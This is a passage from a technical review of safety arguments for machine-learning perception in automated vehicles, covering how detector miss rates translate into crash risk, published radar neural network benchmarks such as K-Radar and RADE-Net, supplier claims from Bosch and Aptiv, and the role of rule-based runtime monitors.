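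*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK among the existing safety cases for machine learning in vehicles, but describes earlier approaches as hard to apply to newer vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and text instructions and output driving actions. SMIRK's case depends on a separate pedestrian detector whose bounding boxes the developers can compare with the pedestrians' true positions. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of detections to which developers could apply a limit on missed pedestrians.

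## Linking detector errors to the risk of a crash

SMIRK's developers set a limit on missed pedestrians without working out how often a car whose network met that limit would hit someone. A test score counts a detector's errors in a set of images, but the risk of a crash depends on which objects the detector misses, for how long, and what the car is doing at the time.

Standard scores give every miss equal weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, notes that the method with the best benchmark result may not be good enough, and that one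 with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

The length of a miss matters because the car keeps moving. Suppose a car travels at speed v, its brakes respond after a delay t, and the woman beside the lorry is at distance R when the network first reports her. To stop in time, the car must brake at v²/(2(R − vt)). At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a distance of 30 metres, that is 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. If the network misses her for two more frames, at ten frames a second, the car must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. If it misses her for 12 more frames instead of two, she is 13 metres away when it reports her, and the car must brake at 10.5, above the 10 that Kaul and colleagues take as a vehicle's limit.

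The effect of detector errors on crash risk also depends on the type of road and the speed. In the mathematical model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same probability of a perception failure reduces safety more on open roads than at intersections when speeds are high, but the reverse is true at low speeds. A single detection rate for all roads is therefore not enough to determine the risk. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* proposes dividing the operational design domain into small areas and testing most where the risk is highest.

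### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The software that uses its output bridges short gaps, so the car fails to brake only if the detector misses her in all five frames before braking must begin. If the misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if her coat or pose causes the misses, a miss in the first frame means a miss in all five, and the chance stays near 10%.

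Most real cases will lie somewhere between these two. If c is the chance that the detector misses her again after it has just missed her, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1 × c⁴:

| Chance of another miss after a miss | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 160 |
| 90% | 1 in 15 |
| 100% (the same cause in every frame) | 1 in 10 |

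The detector has the same 10% miss rate in every row. A small group of people whom the detector always misses can have a similar effect. If it never recognises one pedestrian in 100 and its other misses are independent, the chance of failure is about 1%, a thousand times higher than for fully independent frames. Developers can't detect this by testing on shuffled single images. They need recordings of whole encounters with many different people to see whether the misses cluster. In SMIRK's tests, the extra misses caused by the check for unfamiliar inputs clustered on the construction worker.

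Even if misses are independent from frame to frame, the 1 in 100,000 figure is only the chance of missing five particular frames in a row. A four-second encounter has 40 frames, and the chance of five misses in a row somewhere in it is about 1 in 3,000.

Bridging also works only for an object that the detector has reported before. If the detector never reports the woman, the software has no earlier detection to use. According to *TRIM* (2026), a proposal for a runtime monitor, the planning software then gets no sign that an object is missing, while the detector otherwise seems reliable.

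### From a crash rate down to single frames

Salay and Czarnecki, who had reviewed the methods of ISO 26262, later worked with the Japanese supplier DENSO on how a detector's errors affect the car's risk. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier safety cases made claims about the vehicle, such as at most 89 crashes per million miles, and about the network, such as finding the traffic lights in 87% of images, without showing how the network's performance affects the vehicle's safety. The paper's template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), links the two with a chain of probabilities.

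The template treats driving as a series of states, one per sensor frame. Its top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, in a randomly chosen state, stays below a set limit. Developers break this limit down step by step:

1. They divide it among the hazards from the vehicle's hazard analysis, such as a stopped car ahead, and keep a remainder for hazards that nobody listed.
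2. For each hazard, they multiply three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.
3. They split the error rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or a crowded scene, and weight each condition by how common it is.
4. They use a formula to relate the harmful sequence to the rate of errors in single frames, which they can measure on test data.

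Only the frame error rates depend on the particular network, so when the developers retrain it, they measure those rates again and recalculate the rest. This makes the safety case easier to maintain. The test also excludes harmless errors. For the hazard of a stopped car, it counts only misses of the car directly ahead.

Salay and colleagues analyzed that hazard for a car driving at up to 40 km/h with PointPillars, a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker, which follows objects over time, retains an object for nine frames after the detector loses it. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash can follow, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames.

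They then tested the detector on images from KITTI, a public set of recordings from Karlsruhe:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same rate with an allowance for sampling error (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
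| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Together these give about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and calculate a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state, or about one crash every 126 hours or 5,000 km. This hazard alone would cause crashes at more than three times the rate of 89 per million miles in the example claim.

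The figure is an upper limit, though, and much of it comes from the small number of test frames. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames leave a wide margin for sampling error. Without the allowance for sampling error, the same formula gives about 1 in 1.7 million approaches. Developers can use the template to see where more testing would tighten the limit most.

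Some other assumptions are also cautious. Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses as a crash, although the tracker could bridge two separate groups of nine. However, their formula treats frame failures as independent, which can understate the risk. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

If the detector never recognises one car in 1,000, the chance of a crash per approach is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. If the whole 5.2% consisted of such cars, the vehicle using the detector would crash about every 10 km. The test cannot rule this out, because Salay and colleagues estimated only how often the detector misses a car in a single frame.

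The miss rate a carmaker can tolerate depends heavily on whether misses are independent from frame to frame. Suppose it accepts one crash of this kind per million kilometres, or per two million approaches. The detector could then miss about 5% of frames if misses were independent, but if they persisted throughout an approach, it could fail to recognise at most one car in two million.

The argument also relies on the assumptions that all other parts of the car work as designed, that the detector gives the right position and speed for every car it finds, and that the roads resemble the test data, which show a small city by day in clear summer weather.

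The objection that failure modes are incompletely covered applies to the remainder in step 1, which Salay and colleagues leave unknown in their example. They suggest that developers could base it on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US government list of pre-crash situations does not cover. But the list describes crashes of human drivers. An automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do, for example because it keeps failing to recognise a lorry with an unusual load, so its remainder could be larger.

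### The German argument for pedestrian detection

Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), from Fraunhofer, Continental, Bosch and Volkswagen, started from a vaguer expectation, that a car should not hit pedestrians. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, they call the distance between such an expectation and a requirement that engineers can test the "semantic gap". To close it, they propose a contract under which the network guarantees a certain performance if certain assumptions hold, for example about the quality of the camera signal. In their example, a later component checks the detections over time and compares them with radar and lidar.

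Their sample acceptance criterion is a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, with errors spread equally across all scenarios. The rate is the share of inputs for which the network makes a correct detection with confidence above a threshold, such as 70%. The criterion is meant to make the probability that both the network and the later component miss a pedestrian "sufficiently low".

The chapter does not say how low that is, or why 95% is enough to achieve it. Suppose the remaining 5% were all missed pedestrians, and the car is allowed to fail to brake in at most one encounter in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration of an acceptance criterion. If the network misses the same person in every frame, the rest of the system must catch all but one in 500 of the people it misses. Without such a figure, the developers of the later component don't know how good it has to be.

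Spreading the errors equally keeps developers from hiding a dangerous weakness behind a good average, but it does not limit how long the network may miss one person. An equal spread is also not the safest, because a car at 50 km/h has less time to recover from a miss than one at walking pace. Developers should therefore demand fewer errors at the higher speed.

Burton and colleagues consider it feasible only in trivial cases to establish a failure rate by testing alone, so they combine four kinds of evidence:

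- Measured failure rates. The test report should justify how far a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct, and it should identify the missed pedestrians that matter most.
- Tests for known weaknesses of neural networks. For example, developers add artificial rain, noise or blur to images and check whether the network still performs as required.
- Measures during development, such as better training data and tools for finding weak spots.
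- Measures while the car is driving, such as a rain sensor or a check for unfamiliar inputs that detects when the car has left its operational design domain.

The chapter's most concrete result comes from a tool for finding weak spots, which plots each pedestrian's height in the image against how well the network located that person. The network usually located tall pedestrians well. When the analysts opened the images where it did not, they found that some of the people were riding bicycles. This suggested that the network was weak on cyclists, a hypothesis they could test further. Such a weakness would affect a cyclist in every frame, causing persistent misses that an average conceals. The analysts can find such a group only if the test data contain it.

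Burton and colleagues believe that a convincing safety case is possible if developers acknowledge the network's limits and determine the remaining failures with sufficient confidence. Someone must also define an acceptable remaining risk, which they call an open challenge. They leave how to combine the different kinds of evidence to future research. ISCaP includes the calculations that their argument lacks, but its worked example covers only one hazard.

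### Burton's causal model

The chapter's lead author developed the reasoning further in a paper of the same year. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a chain from the cause of a weakness to a failure of the system. For the woman beside the lorry, it could run as follows:

1. Cause: the training data contain too few people standing next to large vehicles.
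2. Insufficiency: the network has not learned to separate such a person from the vehicle.
3. Triggering condition: a lorry stands at the kerb where she steps into the road.
4. Error: the network leaves her out of the object list.
5. Failure: the later processing steps do not make up for the error, and the car does not brake.

Developers can break this chain by preventing errors with better training data or by catching them through comparison with another sensor. Burton measures the second kind of protection by its diagnostic coverage, the share of the network's errors that it catches. Developers have to know this share for each class of error, because a method that filters out most false detections may do nothing about missed pedestrians. Burton writes that missed detections can be harder to spot afterwards than false ones, and that some classes of error may have no effective protection during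 driving. Training then has to prevent almost all errors in those classes.

For a system to be acceptably safe, the model also requires that it keep its guarantee with at least a set probability when an input meets the assumptions. To calculate this probability exactly, developers would have to know how often every possible input occurs, which Burton considers impossible for road traffic. They instead estimate it from the share of test inputs on which the system fails, treating every input as equally likely.

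A made-up example shows how a test can underestimate the miss rate. Suppose a network misses 10% of pedestrians beside lorries and 0.1% of all others. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test data are beside lorries, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. On a delivery street where 20% of pedestrians are beside lorries, the network would miss about 2.1%, roughly ten times the measured rate.

Burton's criterion for pedestrian detection addresses persistent errors. In any sequence of N images, the network must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often and accurately enough for the car to avoid a collision. To rule out five misses in a row, for example, N would be five and the network would have to detect the pedestrian at least once in those images. Burton explains that later processing can filter out scattered errors, while consecutive errors may be harder to detect. He leaves N and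 the detection rate for the developers to set.

Burton describes the step from the collected evidence to the real failure rate as a "leap of faith" that should be as small as possible. Developers can use his model to see which link in the chain each test supports, but not to measure the size of the leap. He did not test the model on any network, and he writes that researchers still have to investigate the causal links empirically.

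### What recorded drives show

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied ISCaP to real camera images. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector, on images from BDD100K, a driving dataset with varied weather, streets and times of day. A second program sorted 6,127 of the images into ten groups with similar conditions and predicted which groups the detector was unreliable in. Salvi and colleagues excluded two groups of city street images from the operational design domain, one from clear nights and one from overcast days, and calculated the risk for the other eight.

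Salvi and colleagues obtained an error rate of 23% and a limit of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state for the stopped-car hazard, more than 2,000 times the PointPillars figure. That limit would mean a crash about every 2 km. The detectors and data differ, but the calculation differs more, because Salvi and colleagues treat every miss in a single frame as a crash, even though they describe the same tracker, which bridges nine frames. Applying the original rule would hardly help, because a detector that misses 23% of frames misses about 13 out of 55 on average, just short of the critical 14.

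The 23% is also hard to reconcile with their test of runtime monitors on 2,626 other images, of which they kept the 87% within the reduced domain. The test results imply that only about 0.5% of these images contained a dangerous miss. The difference may arise because the 23% includes misses of other cars, or because it refers only to images with a car ahead. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose caught none of the dangerous misses in this test and raised a false alarm in about 3% of images. The study shows how to calculate a crash figure from real detection results, but the figure is too crude to support a decision about a car.

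Kaul and colleagues, from CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, examined individual errors instead of calculating a total risk. They ran three detection systems on recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Two of the systems use only lidar, and the third, BEVFusion, combines lidar with cameras. For each missed car or truck, they calculated how hard the recording car would have had to brake, much as in the calculation for the woman above, and took the highest value during the miss. They classed a miss as critical if that value was 4 metres per second squared or more. For false detections, they added up the speed the car would have lost by braking for objects that were not there.

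Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds. On nuScenes, the three systems together missed 12,656 cars and trucks, and 2,946 of these misses, or 23%, counted as critical. This share depends heavily on how the analysis decides whether a collision is possible. The main method includes every vehicle that could conceivably reach the car's path and ignores lanes, so about 90% of the critical missed cars were not in the car's path. A stricter method, which assumes each vehicle continues its current motion, left 47 critical misses, or 0.4%, but it can overlook collisions that result from a later manoeuvre. The share of misses that would matter on the road could lie anywhere between 0.4% and 23%.

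The results also show why detectors cannot be ranked by a single score. For cars on nuScenes, BEVFusion caused less than a tenth as much unnecessary braking as AB3DMOT, one of the lidar systems. But it missed more cars (3,865 compared with 3,252), and a larger share of its misses were critical. Which system is safer depends on how the carmaker weighs unnecessary braking against missed vehicles. Kaul and colleagues ran all three systems at the same confidence threshold, and a different threshold could change the comparison.

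The study includes no pedestrians or radar. The detectors did not control the cars, so the study cannot show whether a planner would have avoided a collision. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for safety certification.

Two of their cases count against the assumption that frames fail independently. On Argoverse 2, BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. On nuScenes, it missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane in 38 frames, or about 19 seconds at two frames a second. BEVFusion found 60% of the cars in nuScenes, so if each frame had failed independently with a probability of 40%, the chance of 38 misses in a row would be less than one in a thousand trillion.

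Some of these misses may be position errors, because the analysis counts a vehicle as missed if the detector places it more than two metres from its true centre. Kaul and colleagues also do not report how long misses usually last. Developers would need the distribution of miss durations, measured separately for pedestrians and each kind of vehicle, to replace the independence assumption in a calculation like ISCaP's.

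## What tests of radar neural networks show

The crash calculations in the previous section relied on detectors for lidar and cameras. To do the same for radar, a carmaker would need to know how often a radar network misses an object, for how long and in which conditions. Suppliers make broad claims about their radar networks but publish hardly any measurements. Researchers do publish measurements, but most concern cars and few concern people.

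### What Bosch and Aptiv claim

The German supplier Bosch advertises a front radar that supports deep-learning perception and detects objects up to 530 metres away. On its product page, *Operating principle of the front and corner radar*, Bosch promises "reliably detecting small objects" and consistent performance in all driving conditions, "including adverse weather and high-interference environments". The page gives no test results and doesn't specify what kind of object the radar detects at 530 metres.

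A radar's detection range depends on how much power the object reflects. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object that reflects a hundredth as much can be detected only to about a third of the distance. If the 530 metres refers to a lorry and a pedestrian reflects a hundredth as much, the radar could detect the pedestrian only to about 170 metres.

Michael Ulrich, who leads Bosch Research's project on AI-based radar perception, was more cautious in Autocar Professional's *Bosch uses deep learning radar* (2024). His team trains networks on radar point clouds, which have poor spatial resolution, to "help significantly improve object detection". He added that identifying objects reliably takes several sensors working independently. He gave no figures either.

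Aptiv, another large supplier, does give a figure in *AI/ML Gets the Most From Radar*, which says its learned object classifier achieves "five times better performance" and works especially well in snow, fog and heavy rain. Aptiv doesn't say what it measured. If it counted wrong classifications, the error rate might have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Elsewhere Aptiv credits machine learning with helping to avoid false positives and negatives and to tell apart pedestrians who stand close together. In a Business Wire press release for its eighth-generation radars, it promises "a low error rate" without giving a number.

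Aptiv's most specific claim comes from Kyle Everly, who manages its radar perception programme. He says in Aptiv's *Q&A* that earlier radars would struggle to pick up a pedestrian "masked" by a truck at the same distance and speed, but that the new generation can detect both. He credits this to finer angular resolution and a wider dynamic range, the span between the strongest and weakest echoes a radar can handle at once. The improvement he describes therefore comes largely from the sensor and its signal processing. Everly also says the radars will support ASIL B(D), a safety integrity level that does not measure how often they detect pedestrians.

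### How a radar loses an object or invents one

Radar processing treats every echo as if it had come straight back. Near a guard rail, a wall or another car, part of the signal takes an indirect path, so it arrives late and from the direction of the last surface it hit. The radar then reports a ghost object in the wrong place. The ghost's points can also overlap those from a real object and distort its outline.

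A strong reflector can also appear in directions where there is no object, because a row of antennas focused in one direction always picks up a little of the echoes from other directions. Roldan and colleagues note that this leakage from a nearby object can be 20 decibels, or 100 times, stronger than the echo of a distant pedestrian. In their recordings from Delft, a van produced a ring of false points at the van's distance from the radar when they used a classical detector.

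Interference comes from other radars in the same frequency band. Their chirps add bursts of energy to the received signal, which can raise the background in many cells at once and hide weak echoes. Everly says Aptiv's new processor detects the interference, removes it and restores the damaged part of the signal.

An object's echo strength also changes with its angle to the radar. A car reflects from many points, and the returning waves reinforce or cancel one another. At a wavelength of 3.9 mm, a turn that brings one reflecting point 1 mm closer to the radar relative to another can switch their echoes from reinforcing to cancelling. Points on the same car therefore appear and vanish from one frame to the next.

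A radar can separate a pedestrian's weak echo from that of a lorry at the same distance only if the two differ enough in angle or speed. The radar that Roldan and colleagues used can separate two objects straight ahead if they are at least 1.33 degrees apart, which is 0.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres. Speed could also separate the pedestrian from the lorry, but this is harder when the pedestrian is walking across the radar's line of sight. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second towards the car's path, 3 metres to the side of it and 30 metres ahead, approaches the radar at only 0.15 metres per second.

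Finally, the signal may never reach the object. A lorry can hide a person completely, although radar waves sometimes pass underneath a vehicle. Fog and rain weaken radar much less than they weaken light, but wet snow or mud on the antenna cover can block it.

### What a network can learn, and the RaDelft detector

Ghosts, rings and flicker follow patterns, so a network can learn from examples to deal with them. A ghost behind a guard rail, for example, moves like a mirror image of the real car. In 2024, Roldan and colleagues tested how much consecutive frames and speed information helped the network they trained on lidar data. Given three consecutive frames, the network found 62.1% of the cells that contained an object according to the lidar. It found 58.1% with a single frame and 50.4% without any speed information.

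A network cannot recover an echo the radar never received, and discarding weak echoes before they reach the network also reduces what it detects. When Roldan and colleagues passed on only the strongest 10% of cells, as the developers of an earlier radar network had done to save computing time, the share of cells found fell from 62.1% to 57.9%. Conventional processing before the network risks losing weak echoes, but Aptiv still recommends some. In *How Machine Learning Improves Perception*, the company argues that this processing saves computing power, makes errors easier to trace and adds a second, different method.

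If no usable echo remains, a network can only guess from the surroundings. It might learn that people often step out beside parked lorries, and the car could slow down there. This would be a sensible precaution, but the radar still would not have detected the woman.

The network found 62.1% of the occupied cells and the classical detector found 0.41%. These are shares of cells, not detection rates for objects. A calibration error of a few centimetres moves the classical detector's points into neighbouring cells, where they count as wrong, while the network learns to correct such offsets. The radar also measures height poorly. When Roldan and colleagues left height out, the classical detector found 11.6% of the cells and the network 74.8%. The network's average distance error was 29% smaller than the classical detector's without height, compared with 77% smaller when height was included.

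The network also wrongly marks as occupied 2.8% of the cells that the lidar shows as empty. Only about 1% of all cells contain an object, so the network marks more than four wrong cells for every correct one. Many of the wrong cells lie at the edges of real objects and do little harm, since they only make the objects appear slightly too large.

Roldan and colleagues tested the network at distances of up to 50 metres on two of their seven city recordings, neither of which was used to train it. They give no results by weather or type of road user. The test uses lidar data as the correct answers, so it cannot show how the radar performs in fog that stops the lidar from working.

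### Average precision

Most other radar tests score whole objects and report average precision (AP). As in the SMIRK tests, a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the space the two boxes share divided by the total space they cover.

The testers then go through the boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest. After each box they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, from 0 to 100%.

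An average precision of 70% does not mean that the network misses 30% of objects. Suppose a test contains ten cars:

- Detector A draws seven boxes, all correct, and never finds the other three cars. Its precision is 100% up to a recall of 70% and zero after that, so its average precision is 70%.
- Detector B finds all ten cars, but false boxes are spread evenly among the correct ones, so that about 70% of its boxes are correct at every level of recall. Its average precision is also about 70%.

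Detector A misses 30% of the cars. Detector B misses none but produces about four false boxes. A carmaker has to choose one confidence threshold, and a safety case needs the miss rate at that threshold. Average precision combines all the thresholds, so nobody can calculate that miss rate from it.

The score also depends on how much overlap the testers require. For example, the same boxes from the radar network RADE-Net score 64.1% for cars if the required overlap is 0.3 and 39.0% if it is 0.5.

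### K-Radar and RADE-Net

*K-Radar* (2022) introduced the main public dataset for testing radar in bad weather. The dataset has about 35,000 frames with 93,300 labelled objects in five classes, at distances of up to 120 metres. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) reports that it contains 58 recordings and seven types of weather, and does not use other datasets of this kind because they have too little data from varied weather and scenes. Much of the public evidence on radar neural networks in bad weather therefore comes from the same 58 recordings.

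Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, used K-Radar to test a network that works on the radar cube before a threshold has removed any cells. Most of the team work at the chip maker Infineon or at Graz University of Technology. To save memory, they reduce each frame from 260 to 21 megabytes by keeping only the strongest values along some dimensions of the cube. They compared the network with the original radar network from the K-Radar project, called RTNH, and with networks for other sensors. These are the average precision scores for sedans, the dataset's class for ordinary cars, at an overlap of 0.3:

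| Weather | RADE-Net (radar) | RTNH (radar) | MixedFusion (camera and lidar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.1 | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Normal | 60.7 | 49.9 | 84.5 |
| Overcast | 72.0 | 56.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog | 85.4 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| Rain | 55.4 | 42.0 | 55.3 |
| Sleet | 63.6 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| Light snow | 68.6 | 50.6 | 68.7 |
| Heavy snow | 67.6 | 44.5 | 44.9 |

The results support the suppliers' claim that radar copes well with bad weather, at least for cars. RADE-Net clearly outperforms camera and lidar combined in fog, sleet and heavy snow. The two perform similarly in rain and light snow, and camera and lidar perform much better in normal weather.

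Scores are harder to compare down a column, between weather types. RADE-Net scores 25 points higher in fog than in normal weather, although fog does not help a radar. Leitgeb and colleagues explain that the labelled objects and their distances differ between the weather types, so the foggy recordings may contain cars that are easier to detect. To measure the effect of fog itself, testers would have to record the same scene with and without it.

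The test area is also small. Following the K-Radar rules, Leitgeb and colleagues count only objects up to 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side. At 130 km/h, a car needs about 80 metres to stop even with hard braking, so the test gives little evidence about detecting stationary traffic on a motorway in time to stop. The first processing step alone took 1.1 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres. Leitgeb and colleagues had not yet optimised this step for real-time use.

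### Pedestrians and bicycles

Leitgeb and colleagues then trained the network on several classes of road user at once. The dashes mark conditions for which they give no score:

| Class | All weather | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 56.75 | 55.10 | 83.09 | 49.11 | 61.82 |
| Bus or truck | 40.99 | 37.25 | – | 1.05 | 65.94 |
| Pedestrian | 5.40 | 0.99 | 15.43 | 0.99 | – |
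| Bicycle | 1.49 | 1.49 | – | – | – |

A pedestrian score of 5.4 limits how good the network can be, though it doesn't mean that the network misses 94.6% of pedestrians. With the usual way of calculating average precision, if the network found half the pedestrians, at least eight out of nine of its pedestrian boxes would be false, and a car that braked for every box would be unusable.

Part of the problem is the scoring. If a pedestrian's box is 80 cm wide and the network places it 50 cm to one side, the overlap is 0.23 and the detection counts as wrong. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car leaves an overlap of 0.8. An emergency brake could probably still use the pedestrian detection, so a safety test should count it as correct. Leitgeb and colleagues name three causes in the radar and the data: pedestrians and cyclists reflect weakly, leakage from larger objects hides them,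 and K-Radar contains few of them.

Other studies using K-Radar rarely test pedestrian detection. *DinoRADE* (2026) reports that studies mostly evaluate detection of sedans and buses or trucks, and that only one earlier study also included pedestrians and bicycles. *RAF* (2026) combines camera, lidar and radar and groups the recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscures the camera image, but its K-Radar results cover only sedans.

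Motional, a US developer of self-driving cars, claims progress on this weakness. It reports that a network working directly on the radar's raw signal tripled average precision for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. That factor means little without the starting score, since tripling a score like RADE-Net's 5.4 would give only about 16.

### The last metres before a crash

Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues (2026), from the Ingolstadt University of Applied Sciences and the supplier Continental, studied the moments before a crash, which public datasets leave out. In *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures*, they aim to detect an unavoidable collision early enough for the car to prepare its airbags and seat belts. They have submitted the manuscript, dated August, to the engineering society IEEE for publication.

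They give two reasons why public radar data don't help. The lidar that provides the true positions usually sits on the roof and has a blind spot close to the car, so few nearby objects have labels. The recordings also show ordinary traffic and seldom include the moments before a crash. A network trained and tested on such data therefore has almost no examples of situations where an error matters most.

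Zaumseil and colleagues recorded their own data by driving a single car past or towards a stationary radar while a positioning system recorded the car's location. One set has 11,304 frames from a high-resolution research radar, with the car driving at 20 km/h. The other has 8,646 frames from four of Continental's production radars, with the car driving at 10 to 30 km/h. The research radar recorded about 711 points per frame, and the four production radars together recorded about nine.

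The network takes a top-down image of the radar points, with 10 cm pixels, and estimates the car's position and heading from a single frame. A second, small network estimates the car's speed. The image includes the speeds of the turning wheels, which differ from the speed of the body because the top of a wheel moves at twice the car's speed and the bottom stands still on the road. The radar could detect these differences, called micro-Doppler signatures, at up to 14 metres.

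The network performed worst when an oncoming car overlapped with the radar's position, as in a frontal collision. The radar then detects little more than the front of the car, and reflections add ghost points. In these runs, the network missed the car in 29 of the 208 frames (13.9%) where the car was less than five metres away. Zaumseil and colleagues then enlarged every point in the image to fill the neighbouring pixels too. After retraining, the network missed the car in 4 of the 208 frames (1.9%), but it also missed the car in two frames between 5 and 12 metres, where it had missed none before.

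This is a clear improvement on a specific known weakness. But as with SMIRK's images, the 208 frames are much weaker evidence than 208 separate encounters would be. The results also cover only misses. Larger points might make ghosts look more like cars, and a false detection could deploy an airbag unnecessarily, so a safety assessor would also need the rate of false detections.

To measure how much the network relies on the wheels, the team changed the test data without retraining the network. When they replaced the wheel speeds with the speed of the body, the network missed the car in 17.3% of the same close-range frames. When they deleted the wheel points, it missed the car in 34.6%. Both tests used the version without enlarged points. Part of the second increase could come from having fewer points, because the wheels supply about two thirds of the points.

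With the production radars, Zaumseil and colleagues compared the network with two conventional trackers, which follow a car over many frames. The standard tracker treats the car as a single point, and the more advanced one also estimates its size and shape. The team gives the errors for six test runs, which average out as follows:

| Average error | Standard tracker | Advanced tracker | Network |
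|---|---|---|---|
| Position, x direction | 2.02 m | 0.44 m | 0.27 m |
| Position, y direction | 1.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Heading | 6.2° | 4.1° | 8.1° |
| Speed | 2.9 km/h | 1.9 km/h | 4.0 km/h |

Zaumseil and colleagues conclude that the network does better than the standard tracker, "particularly in critical avoidance situations". This is true for position, but the network's heading error was larger than the standard tracker's in all three runs with an avoiding manoeuvre, and was 18 degrees in the worst of them. Its heading and speed were less accurate than the advanced tracker's in every run. A system that prepares airbags needs heading and speed to predict where and how hard the car will hit. Engert and colleagues later set out to correct the heading errors of this kind of network.

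The network's main advantage should be that it reacts faster, since it needs only one frame while a tracker needs several to settle. A car appearing suddenly from behind an obstacle would show the difference, but the test runs did not include this case, and the trackers could follow the car from far away. The team says the network missed the car in some frames with the production radars, but doesn't say how many. The team plans further tests with other types of vehicle.

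### Which failures the tests cover

| Failure | Test that includes it | What nobody has measured in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost objects | Pre-crash study, as a cause of misses | How often a network reports a ghost as a car |
| Interference from other radars | None | Misses with many other radars nearby |
| Echoes that come and go | RaDelft, pre-crash study | How many frames in a row a network loses an object |
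| Weak reflectors | RADE-Net, for pedestrians and bicycles | The miss rate at a fixed confidence threshold |
| A person beside a large vehicle | None separately | Whether the pedestrian is found, and at what distance |
| Fog, rain and snow | RADE-Net, mainly for cars | The same scene in good and bad weather |
| Snow or dirt on the radar | None | How much range is left, and whether the car notices |
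| Objects closer than five metres | Pre-crash study, for one car | Pedestrians, cyclists and a moving radar |

Engineers already know about every failure in this table, so under ISO 21448 the gaps in the right-hand column belong to area 2, the known unsafe scenarios. Suppliers could close many of these gaps with ordinary tests. Aptiv, for example, could place a pedestrian dummy beside a truck at a range of distances and publish how often its new radar and the previous generation each detect the dummy.

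Area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios, is harder to test with benchmarks because a benchmark contains only what happened during its recordings. A network's score on K-Radar can improve for years without showing how the network handles situations missing from the dataset's 58 drives.

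## Checking a radar network against physics and fixed rules

No collection of recordings will contain every street scene, so some engineers add a runtime monitor instead of trying to prove that the network itself is safe. The monitor is a separate program that checks the network's output while the car is driving. It follows rules that people wrote, and it is small enough for developers to specify, review and test with the ordinary methods of ISO 26262. These engineers argue that nobody has to certify the network if the monitor catches its dangerous errors and the car then responds safely.

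The acceptance criterion in the earlier example allowed the car to fail to brake in one encounter in 10,000. A network that misses one in 1,000 pedestrians on a collision course fails ten times too often. A monitor that catches 90% of those misses reduces the rate to the allowed level, because 1/1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/10,000. Burton calls the 90% diagnostic coverage. Developers don't need to know why the network fails, as long as the coverage figure is right.

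### What the argument requires of the monitor

To protect the woman who steps out beside the lorry, the monitor has to meet several conditions:

- It needs evidence of the woman that does not come from the network. If it reads only the network's object list, a street with a missing pedestrian looks the same as an empty one.
- One of its rules has to cover the error. A rule against impossible speeds does nothing about a missing person.
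- It has to work where the network fails. A monitor that detects 90% of all pedestrians may detect few of those the network misses, because the same weak echo can defeat both.
- The alarm has to come early enough, and the car's response has to be safe. At 50 km/h, a monitor that waits half a second for confirmation uses up 7 metres of road.
- False alarms have to be rare.
- Developers have to build the monitor to the integrity level that the safety argument assigns to it, and run it on hardware suitable for that level.

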